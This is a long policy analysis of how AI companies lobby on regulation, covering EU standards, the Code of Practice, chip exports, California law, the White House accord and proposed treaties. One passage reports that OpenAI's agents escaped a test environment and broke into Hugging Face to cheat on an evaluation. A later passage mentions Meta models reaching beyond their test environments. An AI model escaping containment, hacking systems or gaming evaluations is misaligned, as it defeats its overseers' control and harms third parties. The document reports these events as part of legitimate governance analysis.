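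Companies may also prefer an international standard because it is weaker. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee on AI standards, told Corporate Europe Observatory for *Bias baked in* (2025) that global players want European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. A company's preference could reflect either motive. The two would be easier to tell apart if the company said whether it would accept a strict international standard.

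European manufacturers say little in their own papers about whether they prefer international or European standards. The clearest example is MedTech Europe's request that regulators accept existing device frameworks, which rely on standards such as ISO 14971 for managing risk. DigitalEurope said that international standards could not simply be reused for the Act, but it was explaining why the European standards were late, so this doesn't show which it would prefer.

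### Who writes the standards

SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC, writes international AI standards. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China. The European committee, JTC 21, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national bodies of EU countries and some neighbours. In July 2026 SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development, compared with 18 and 35 for JTC 21, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The committees' work overlaps because part of JTC 21's job is to consider whether to adopt international standards, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*.

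Multinationals, including non-European ones, can join the national standards body of each EU country where they have a branch, then send people to the European committee JTC 21 through several delegations. Corporate Europe Observatory searched public sources such as LinkedIn and found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives came from American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Huawei also had four, while most European companies had only one representative. An unnamed expert described people from seven countries who made similar points and turned out to have the same line manager.

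The European Commission cited a 2025 survey of the committee in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants in that survey, but Corporate Europe Observatory had put companies and consultancies together at 55%.

The way consultants are classified could explain the whole difference between the two counts. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample had described themselves as independent, the industry share would fall from 55% to 38%. Neither count is very reliable, because one depends on people who advertise their work online and the other on people who answered a questionnaire. The committee's online platform records which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, so outsiders can't settle the question.

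Participants' roles affect their power, as well as their numbers. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's work on inclusion. EU grants help to pay for this, averaging €1.65 million a year for Small Business Standards and €366,000 for the unions across all their work on standards. That may be enough to keep a few specialists involved, but a large company can also send staff who wrote its internal AI policy and can offer it as the first draft.

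On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* found no maladministration by the Commission. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them, but encouraged it to push the standards bodies to be more transparent.

### Finding the differences inside an association

An association with large and small members has to publish one position, even though those members may want different things, particularly on exemptions for small firms. BDI avoided this conflict by asking for relief for both groups. An association that can't satisfy everyone may instead ask for clarity, as the Consumer Technology Association did in its trade barrier filing.

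Researchers can look for disagreements by comparing an association's paper with papers that narrower groups wrote at about the same time. BDI wanted all the product laws in Annex I to get the flexible treatment that cars have, while VDMA asked for this at least for machinery. This is more a difference in priorities than a disagreement, but it shows what machinery makers would settle for if the broader demand failed.

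Separate letters signed by companies can also show where they differ from their industry association. Philips, which makes medical equipment, signed a letter calling for a pause that would also allow further simplification of the Act, while MedTech Europe stressed that the Act's substance should stay. The letter came eight months before MedTech Europe's paper, so the difference may reflect timing. Stronger evidence of disagreement would be an association that reports a minority view, as techUK did on the British cyber security code, or a member that publicly rejects its association's paper.

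Small firms' positions are the easiest to miss, because few of these firms can afford to publish a paper or send someone to a standards committee. Asking them directly would be more reliable than reading industry associations' papers. If an association surveys its members, the results are more useful when broken down by company size and published with the number of replies, because an overall majority could consist entirely of small firms or of the few large ones that answered.

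### The dispute over chip exports

Chipmakers have few duties under AI safety rules, so their main disputes with government are about export controls. These limit who may buy chips, whereas safety rules govern how companies build and use AI. Export law doesn't require buyers with unrestricted access to American chips to test the models they train, and a Chinese company that tests its models carefully still can't buy the best chips.

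Nvidia sells AI chips and loses customers when Washington tightens export controls. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the existing controls a failure. The company argues that they push Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei. Anthropic, which needs large numbers of chips to train its models, wants tighter controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urges American officials to close loopholes that give Chinese developers access to American chips, and predicts that doing so could secure a 12- to 24-month lead over them.

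Anthropic disputes Nvidia's argument about domestic suppliers. It cites an analysis of the two chipmakers' plans, which estimated that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is right, the controls have not yet produced a serious substitute. The estimate does not cover how quickly Huawei might catch up after 2027, which matters more to Nvidia's long-term sales.

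The two companies' positions match their commercial interests. Controls restrict Anthropic's Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. Anthropic can also use chips designed by Google and Amazon, so it depends less on Nvidia's success than a company with one supplier. These interests don't make its security argument wrong, but because commercial and security motives would both lead it to support controls, its support isn't evidence of which matters more.

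Anthropic also presents export controls as a way to make safety rules easier to adopt. It argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. But a larger American lead would not require anyone to test a model, and it might make Beijing less willing to accept common rules. Anthropic, however, expects talks with China to go better when the United States is well ahead.

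The dispute also covers chipmaking machines. Anthropic praises ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the circuits on advanced chips, as one of the firms behind the democracies' lead. But it also wants tighter limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China, which would cost ASML business. ASML signed the European letter asking for a pause on the AI Act, but that request concerned safety rules and doesn't show its view on export controls. The Business Times' *How Silicon Valley brought its AI fight to Washington* (2026) observes that American lawmakers working on export rules can no longer treat the technology industry as a single lobbying bloc.

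## What frontier developers have done, compared with what they have said

Anthropic and Nvidia lose almost nothing by arguing publicly about chip exports. But frontier developers have also made decisions that cost them money or narrowed their options. They have signed or refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, written safety procedures for two governments at once and, in a few cases, held back a model.

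Such decisions are better evidence of a company's aims than announcements, because a company with different aims would often have decided differently. But some cost less than they seem to. The AI Act binds a developer whether or not it signs the Code, so signing costs only the difference between following the Code and proving compliance another way. Suppose, with invented figures, that following the Code costs €10 million, while assembling separate evidence and answering the Commission's questions about it would cost €12 million. Signing saves €2 million, so even a developer that disliked the whole Code would sign. A company may also accept a mild rule to fend off a stricter one, as DuPont did with the Montreal Protocol.

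### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The largest developers announced whether they would sign in July 2025, shortly before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began.

| Developer | Decision | Reason it gave at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Part of offering capable, secure models to Europeans |
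| Anthropic | Signed | The Code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| Google | Signed, with complaints | Europeans should have good AI tools, but the Code could slow releases, expose trade secrets and depart from EU copyright law |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Supports AI safety, but considers the rest harmful to innovation and the copyright terms an overreach |
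| Meta | Refused | The Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act |

Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed too. In May 2026, AESOP Academy (2026), an AI education site, still listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as signatories, but not Meta.

The Commission could not fine any model provider until August 2026, so the signatories made their promises a year before they risked a fine for breaking them. Signing can also be weak evidence of a company's views on regulation. Mistral signed in the same month that it joined the call for a two-year pause on the Act, and may have wanted the easiest way to comply if the campaign for a pause failed.

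xAI's choice says more, because it picked between chapters. It accepted the one on severe risks and rejected the one on copyright, so safety rules were not its main objection. It still has to show the Commission by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta rejected the whole Code, so it is hard to tell which part it objected to most. Copyright is a plausible candidate, since Google and xAI complained about it too. Another possible reason is that Meta has released models that anyone can download, and a developer can't easily monitor or withdraw those copies. By refusing, Meta gave up the simplest way to show that it complies with the Act. Its lawyers presumably thought the Code demanded more than the Act does, or wanted room to dispute what the Act requires. Meta was also asking the EU to pause enforcement, so its refusal was consistent with its lobbying.

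### Whether EU practice applies outside the EU

A developer's signature on the EU Code means very little to people in Brazil or Japan unless the developer also follows the Code there. Readers can partly check whether OpenAI does so by using its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published on 28 May 2026, about nine weeks before the Commission could start fining model providers. The document is both the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and a public summary of the one that the EU Code requires.

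OpenAI combined the EU and American state rules. Its definition of a severe risk includes the American thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It lists cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as risks, all of which the state laws also cover in some form. It also lists harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, which the EU Code includes but the state laws do not count as a catastrophic risk.

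Critics noticed that in April 2025 OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, according to FeedBagel's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* (2026). The EU therefore seems to have brought the risk back into an OpenAI document that also covers models sold to Americans, which is a small de facto Brussels effect.

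The effect is mostly on paper so far. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

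OpenAI also limits some promises to Europe. It promises to reassess a model and update its report on that model if something undermines its reasons for thinking the model safe enough, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. It promises a plan for correcting breaches of the EU Code but makes no matching promise for California. OpenAI Ireland is responsible for compliance in the EU, and OpenAI OpCo, another company in the group, is responsible for it in California.

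This is roughly what one would expect from Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning about divisible products, since tests cover a model wherever OpenAI sells it, while reports are easy to divide by country. When something goes wrong, OpenAI checks which laws require it to tell an authority and whether telling anyone else is advisable. If Brazil has no such law, whether its regulator is told depends on OpenAI's judgement.

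The framework is also the smaller of OpenAI's two sets of commitments. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements", but calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy, and concludes that a developer will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

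A less suspicious explanation is that a company's lawyers promise less in regulatory filings because regulators can punish the company for breaking those promises. Either way, a country that copied the EU or Californian law would get the version that commits the developer to less. It would also get an authority that can act when the developer breaks its word, which its citizens don't have now.

### OpenAI's changing position on California's law

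On 11 August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its rules once they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code, or reach a safety agreement with a federal agency. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025).

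His reasons were that the Code already contained requirements similar to those California was considering, and that federal and EU bodies could run tests that a state can't, including tests that need national security expertise. He also said that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain if inconsistent rules slowed their American competitors.

Five months after American trade associations asked the White House to stop EU-style AI law from spreading, OpenAI was asking California to adopt part of it. But OpenAI wanted the Code to limit what California could require, while the associations feared that it would add to what other countries required.

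*The Safe Harbor Trap* (2025), a critique by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, argues that OpenAI asked for substitution but called it harmonisation. Harmonised laws share definitions and reduce duplicate paperwork, but each government can still enforce its own law. Under substitution, California would have handed its enforcement to others. The blogger adds that SB 53 would make companies publish their safety procedures, while the Code mostly has them inform regulators and customers. A federal testing agreement can also be a voluntary arrangement to run particular tests, with results the public never sees.

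Several passages that the blogger presents as quotations don't appear in Lehane's letter. One makes his request sound milder by referring to recognising "compliance" with other frameworks, whereas Lehane asked for recognition when a developer signs one. Under his proposal, a company could have signed the Code, neglected it, and still counted as compliant in California until someone in Brussels acted.

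The charge of escape therefore fairly describes what the proposal would have done, but it overstates what OpenAI would have saved. According to the blogger, legislators had removed outside audits from the bill by the end of August and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so a company already preparing for the EU faced little extra work. A wish to avoid a second regulator explains OpenAI's request better than the cost of the paperwork does.

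SB 53 became law that September without accepting the Code as a substitute. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that OpenAI said afterwards it could "live with it", and that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly.

By June 2026 OpenAI wanted Congress to build federal law on state laws. Its blueprint, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would codify the laws of California and New York and the Illinois bill that was then pending. Events in Washington may have helped to change OpenAI's mind. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, summarises a *Politico* report in which executives at frontier companies called the Trump administration's improvised oversight more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed. The administration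 had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. A company in that position may want a statute to limit what officials can demand.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had escaped a test environment and were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to keep stronger cyber security throughout development.

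OpenAI said its own safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. This put it in the position of the exporter that has already paid for compliance and gains if its rivals must pay too. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told *Fortune* that the expense could shield established developers from competition, but that the safeguards might also be needed.

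OpenAI had made the moat argument itself a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules. In announcing the letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) wrote, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." But the existing duty to publish a safety framework applies only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. If the new duties had the same threshold, they would apply to Google, Meta and Anthropic, and start-ups would face them only once their revenue reached it. The objection would be much stronger if California later lowered the threshold.

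A duty to monitor training could also apply to foreign developers that serve Californians, but Lehane had predicted that Chinese companies would ignore such laws. If he was right, OpenAI was now asking for the kind of handicap against China that it had warned Newsom about the year before. This is weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted only a commercial advantage, though having just hacked another company, it also had a strong reason to look responsible.

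### What Anthropic has proposed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made increasingly strict proposals in three essays over the year. Anthropic had supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which focus on disclosure. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could then block a release.

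Anthropic published a detailed framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The AI Act uses the same computing threshold to presume that a model poses systemic risk, while the threshold in New York and Illinois is ten times higher. Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

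Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US government but thought its principles should apply more widely. In the essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their AI policies, share chips and deny them to adversaries. He thought coordinated safety rules would work better and be "less burdensome to industry", because companies could meet compatible standards. Countries would keep authority over their own affairs, and the coalition would make membership attractive enough that others chose to join.

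Amodei's coalition proposal is the clearest request by a frontier developer to extend AI safety rules across borders, and it openly includes a benefit to the developer. His section on the coalition doesn't mention the EU AI Act, even though 27 democracies already apply it. It is unclear whether he wants the US to move towards the EU's rules, the EU to move towards US rules, or each to recognise the other's tests.

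In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

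*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, lists four levels in the last step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei compared one level, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, to the American–Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them.

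The newspaper also applies a game-theory model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two rivals choose whether to pause. In one version, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the time to catch up. The newspaper thinks Amodei assumes this version, since he would deny China chips while the United States slows down. In the model, the laggard stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and cutting its chip supply doesn't increase that fear. If the model is right, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents would do more for a common rule than export controls. Chinese state media were hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times* accusing Amodei of using "regulatory monopolies" to hold back China's AI.

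The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan within two days, and President Trump rejected a slowdown. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it, and regulators could block training too. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help build the next one for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. The law would cover only frontier companies, and Amodei would combine it with chip controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The measures aimed abroad focus more on restricting China than on enlisting other countries' regulators.

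Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, making up some of the lost time.

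According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after listing on the stock market, so investors could not have penalized the company for it before the share sale.

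Anthropic and OpenAI have been slower to give outsiders the access they promised. The blogger thezvi, who supports stricter rules, calls the commitment on evaluators excellent but says it has not been fully kept in practice, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets. Evaluators are working inside Anthropic, but with less freedom than its staff.

### The White House accord

Two weeks after the first slowdown essay, the same companies accepted a far weaker arrangement. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who ordered federal agencies the same day to use that term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that developers should have:

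- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord allows the four layers to become law later but creates no legal duty now. It sets no penalties and doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standards they use, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Musk compared it to companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each grading its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

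AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had all four layers, and that the accord asks for less than any of them had publicly demanded. The second claim fits Anthropic, which wanted regulators to be able to block releases, and OpenAI, which wanted California's law strengthened, but not Nvidia or Meta. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg had played down the fear of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

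Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord with the EU's fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Signing the accord doesn't show that the companies prefer it to European law, because it didn't release them from the AI Act. Four of the six signatories had also signed at least part of the EU Code, and refusing a public invitation from the president would have hurt them more than accepting it.

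Meta's record comes closest to showing a preference, because it refused the Code and signed the accord. Both are voluntary and involve risk management and outside assessment, but the Code helps a regulator enforce a binding law, while the accord leaves the company's own board in charge. Still, the Code has a copyright chapter and the accord doesn't. By September 2026 Meta had also disclosed incidents in which its models reached beyond their test environments, so it may have needed to show concern in a way that it hadn't in July 2025.

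A clearer sign would be a signatory asking the EU to accept the accord's audits as compliance with the AI Act. That would be the opposite of what OpenAI asked of California, and would show that the signatory wanted the American arrangement to replace the European one.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the accusation perplexing and said the company had backed SB 53 only because Congress was slow. He also said that simple rules with thresholds could protect start-ups.

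Sacks kept up the argument as Anthropic's proposals grew. In August 2026 he compared testing before release to the queue at an American driving licence office and predicted that China would win while models waited their turn, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). After the September essay he proposed a test, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He said Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman could slow down without permission if they thought their unreleased models were dangerous, but if they demanded their preferred rules as a condition, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

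Townhall's opinion article *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the case most fully. It contrasts audits, whose fixed cost favours large companies, with liability for harm, which grows with what a product does. In his September essay, Amodei asked for audits and, according to the article, left out product liability. The obvious auditor is METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, but Sacks considers it too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Meta would be the most exposed rival, as its downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

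Officials have reason to worry about rules they write with the largest companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia in August 2026 about testing frontier models. It then kept the resulting voluntary framework private, which, Nolan reports, upset smaller laboratories. AI Central sees the same danger in the accord. If Congress later codifies it, the signatories will have helped write a law they already meet. Large companies can gain this way without exaggerating any risk.

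Amodei's proposals partly answer the charge. In Part 2 he wrote that a company could comply with AI legislation and still be liable for harm, which answers the complaint about liability. He also wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. He argued that voluntary restraint isn't enough because one company's failure could endanger everyone, even if the others acted responsibly.

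Anthropic's training delay meets most of Sacks's test, since the company slowed down without waiting for a law. It did keep asking for one, which Sacks also objected to. Sacks had added that caution is good business after an incident like Hugging Face, because customers want predictable models and courts may award damages. By that reasoning, even a costly delay is selfish, and nothing a developer did could count as evidence against the charge. It is more useful to ask whether a company trying to disadvantage its rivals would have made the same choices as one trying to reduce danger.

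| Choice | To disadvantage rivals | To reduce danger | What developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Offer to accept rules in return for protection from lawsuits | Keep liability as well | Amodei would keep it |
| Stricter state laws | Replace them | Let them stand | OpenAI sought a substitute in 2025; Amodei would let most of them stand |
| Slowing down before a law passes | Wait until rivals must slow down too | Slow down anyway, at least a little | Anthropic delayed training; OpenAI held back a release |
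| Foreign rules | Want them where they burden rivals, and resist a second regulator at home | Accept them if they work, whoever wrote them | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code; Meta refused |

Anthropic's choices fit the second column better than the first. Its revenue threshold would also spare nearly every start-up, which weakens the claim that it wants to drive out small companies. Meta would be covered, but Townhall itself notes that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the previous year, while Anthropic and OpenAI were losing money. A fixed compliance cost is a poor way to hurt a much richer rival. A regulator's power to block a release could hurt Meta more than the paperwork, because the regulator may be warier of a model that can't be recalled after release.

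The waiting period could help or hurt the leading developer, depending on how Congress drafts it. If a model counts as "much more capable" only when it beats every other model, the leader has to wait and its rivals don't. If Congress compares each model with the same company's previous one, a lagging company that makes a big jump has to wait just as long, which helps the leader keep its lead. If Anthropic wanted to hold back its competitors, it would lobby for the second version, and its position on that clause will be easier to judge than its essays.

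OpenAI's record is more mixed. Its 2025 request would have replaced a state law with a promise it had already made, which fits the charge. Its 2026 requests would have spread costs it was already paying, which also fits the charge but could mean the company had learned from the break-in. The day before it signed the accord, OpenAI halted the release of Astra 6.1, a model that had failed its internal safety standards. Holding back a finished product costs money immediately, although releasing a faulty one two months after the Hugging Face incident could have cost much more. OpenAI would be more convincing if it backed an independent yearly audit like the one in Illinois and let someone else choose the auditor.

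Google has done less to act on what it said. The head of Google DeepMind endorsed the September plan, and Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google can reply that the plan was to develop models carefully, not to stop releasing them. But its closest competitors slowed down, and a company that wanted a slower race might at least have done the same.

Meta has consistently acted in line with its interests. It had the most to lose from outside control over releases, and it refused the Code, asked for a pause on the AI Act and played down the danger. Critics rarely accuse it of regulatory capture, because the term usually describes companies that ask for rules. If Meta is wrong about the danger, its opposition to regulation would leave people in every country less protected, and would be just as profitable for Meta as rules that kept out competitors would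 be for Anthropic.

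## Public appeals for international rules, and opinion polls

More than 1,100 employees of Dario Amodei's company and its competitors asked the US government to help make a joint slowdown in AI development possible, about seven weeks before Amodei himself proposed one. Campaigners, unions, rights groups and members of Congress have also appealed for rules that cross borders. Signing an appeal is much easier than delaying a model, so these appeals are evidence of stated positions only. They still show which route each group prefers and how much detail it gave up to win allies.

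### Employees of the AI companies

The employees published their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi supports the request and points out that its aim is to prepare for coordination, not to slow down now. The request therefore comes before any AI safety rule, because governments would need a way to check what is happening in one another's data centres before they could agree to limit the pace of development.

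akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories that day. It had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's employees supplied 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. Willison, another blogger, later recorded a total of 1,324.

The signatories include managers as well as staff. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they include Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An Anthropic engineer risks little by signing alongside the chief executive. The 62 signatures from Meta are more interesting, because these employees asked for international coordination even though Meta had refused the EU's Code of Practice and asked for a pause on the AI Act.

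The comments that 70 signatories left show how little they had to agree on. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he considered a plan better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. The signatories may also disagree about whether they want a treaty.

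Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggests the political climate may explain this. The signatories were asking for help from an administration that had just held back products from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Lawmakers and the Xi visit

Only the president can negotiate with China, so members of Congress who want an agreement have to petition him much as a campaign group would. President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September 2026 gave them an occasion to do so. *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026) reported the first letter while Representative Yassamin Ansari's colleagues were still circulating it. The others appear in Anews' *US House Democrats urge Trump administration for AI diplomacy with China* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* and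 a release from the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the House.

| Letter | Who wrote it | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| To President Trump, circulating on 14 September | Ansari and other House Democrats | American leadership of an international effort to set up a global framework for AI |
| To the secretaries of state and the treasury, 18 September | 29 House Democrats | "Sustained and substantive" talks with China on shared risks |
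| To President Trump, 23 September | Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues | A formal US–China agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models, with technical verification |
| To President Trump, 24 September | The caucus's Democratic and Republican co-chairs and its AI working group | US–China coordination on testing and incident reporting, and consequences for AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure |

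Cantwell and her colleagues also wrote that whatever guardrails the US and China adopted together would "serve as a standard for how the technology is used worldwide." This is an argument for a Brussels effect that starts in Washington and Beijing. It is plausible for testing, because a developer tests a model once for all markets. It is less plausible for how people use the technology, since a US–China agreement would not by itself give a Kenyan or Brazilian regulator any power over an employer that misuses a hiring tool.

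The day before the senators wrote, the president told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The next day the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global safety rules.

Some lawmakers wanted to start with domestic rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that same week, with Ansari among the original sponsors. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the bill would bar developers from training systems with more than 10^25 computing operations until a new federal department is fully staffed and has written safety rules. The bill would also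 permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

Casar wants to pair the pause with an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. He thinks American restraint would show Beijing that Washington is serious. President Trump and Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, reply that China would carry on and benefit. Casar answers that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow them too. He may be right about part of their progress, but Chinese developers also do their own research and could keep learning from American models already on the market.

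In November Ansari wrote that a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Her post didn't mention other countries. Congress can pass a bill without the president negotiating with other countries, though the bill would still need his signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Treaties that limit training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction, have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the most advanced AI development, possibly for decades.

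The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. New York's law places duties on developers once a model passes 10^26 operations, a threshold a hundred times higher than the treaty's ban. To enforce the limit, governments would track down AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep outside them more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025.

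Scher and colleagues want the limit to apply in every country because developers elsewhere would otherwise catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a developer in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under their proposal, countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips, followed if necessary by sanctions and visa bans. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, coalition members could act to disrupt the work.

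The MIRI treaty would extend rules across borders more forcefully than any of the other appeals. A foreign company can avoid the AI Act by staying out of the European market, but it could not avoid the treaty that way. The treaty's executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so a government elsewhere could face pressure to obey limits written by the countries that built the technology. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the danger, and propose offering them security and access to AI infrastructure. They accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

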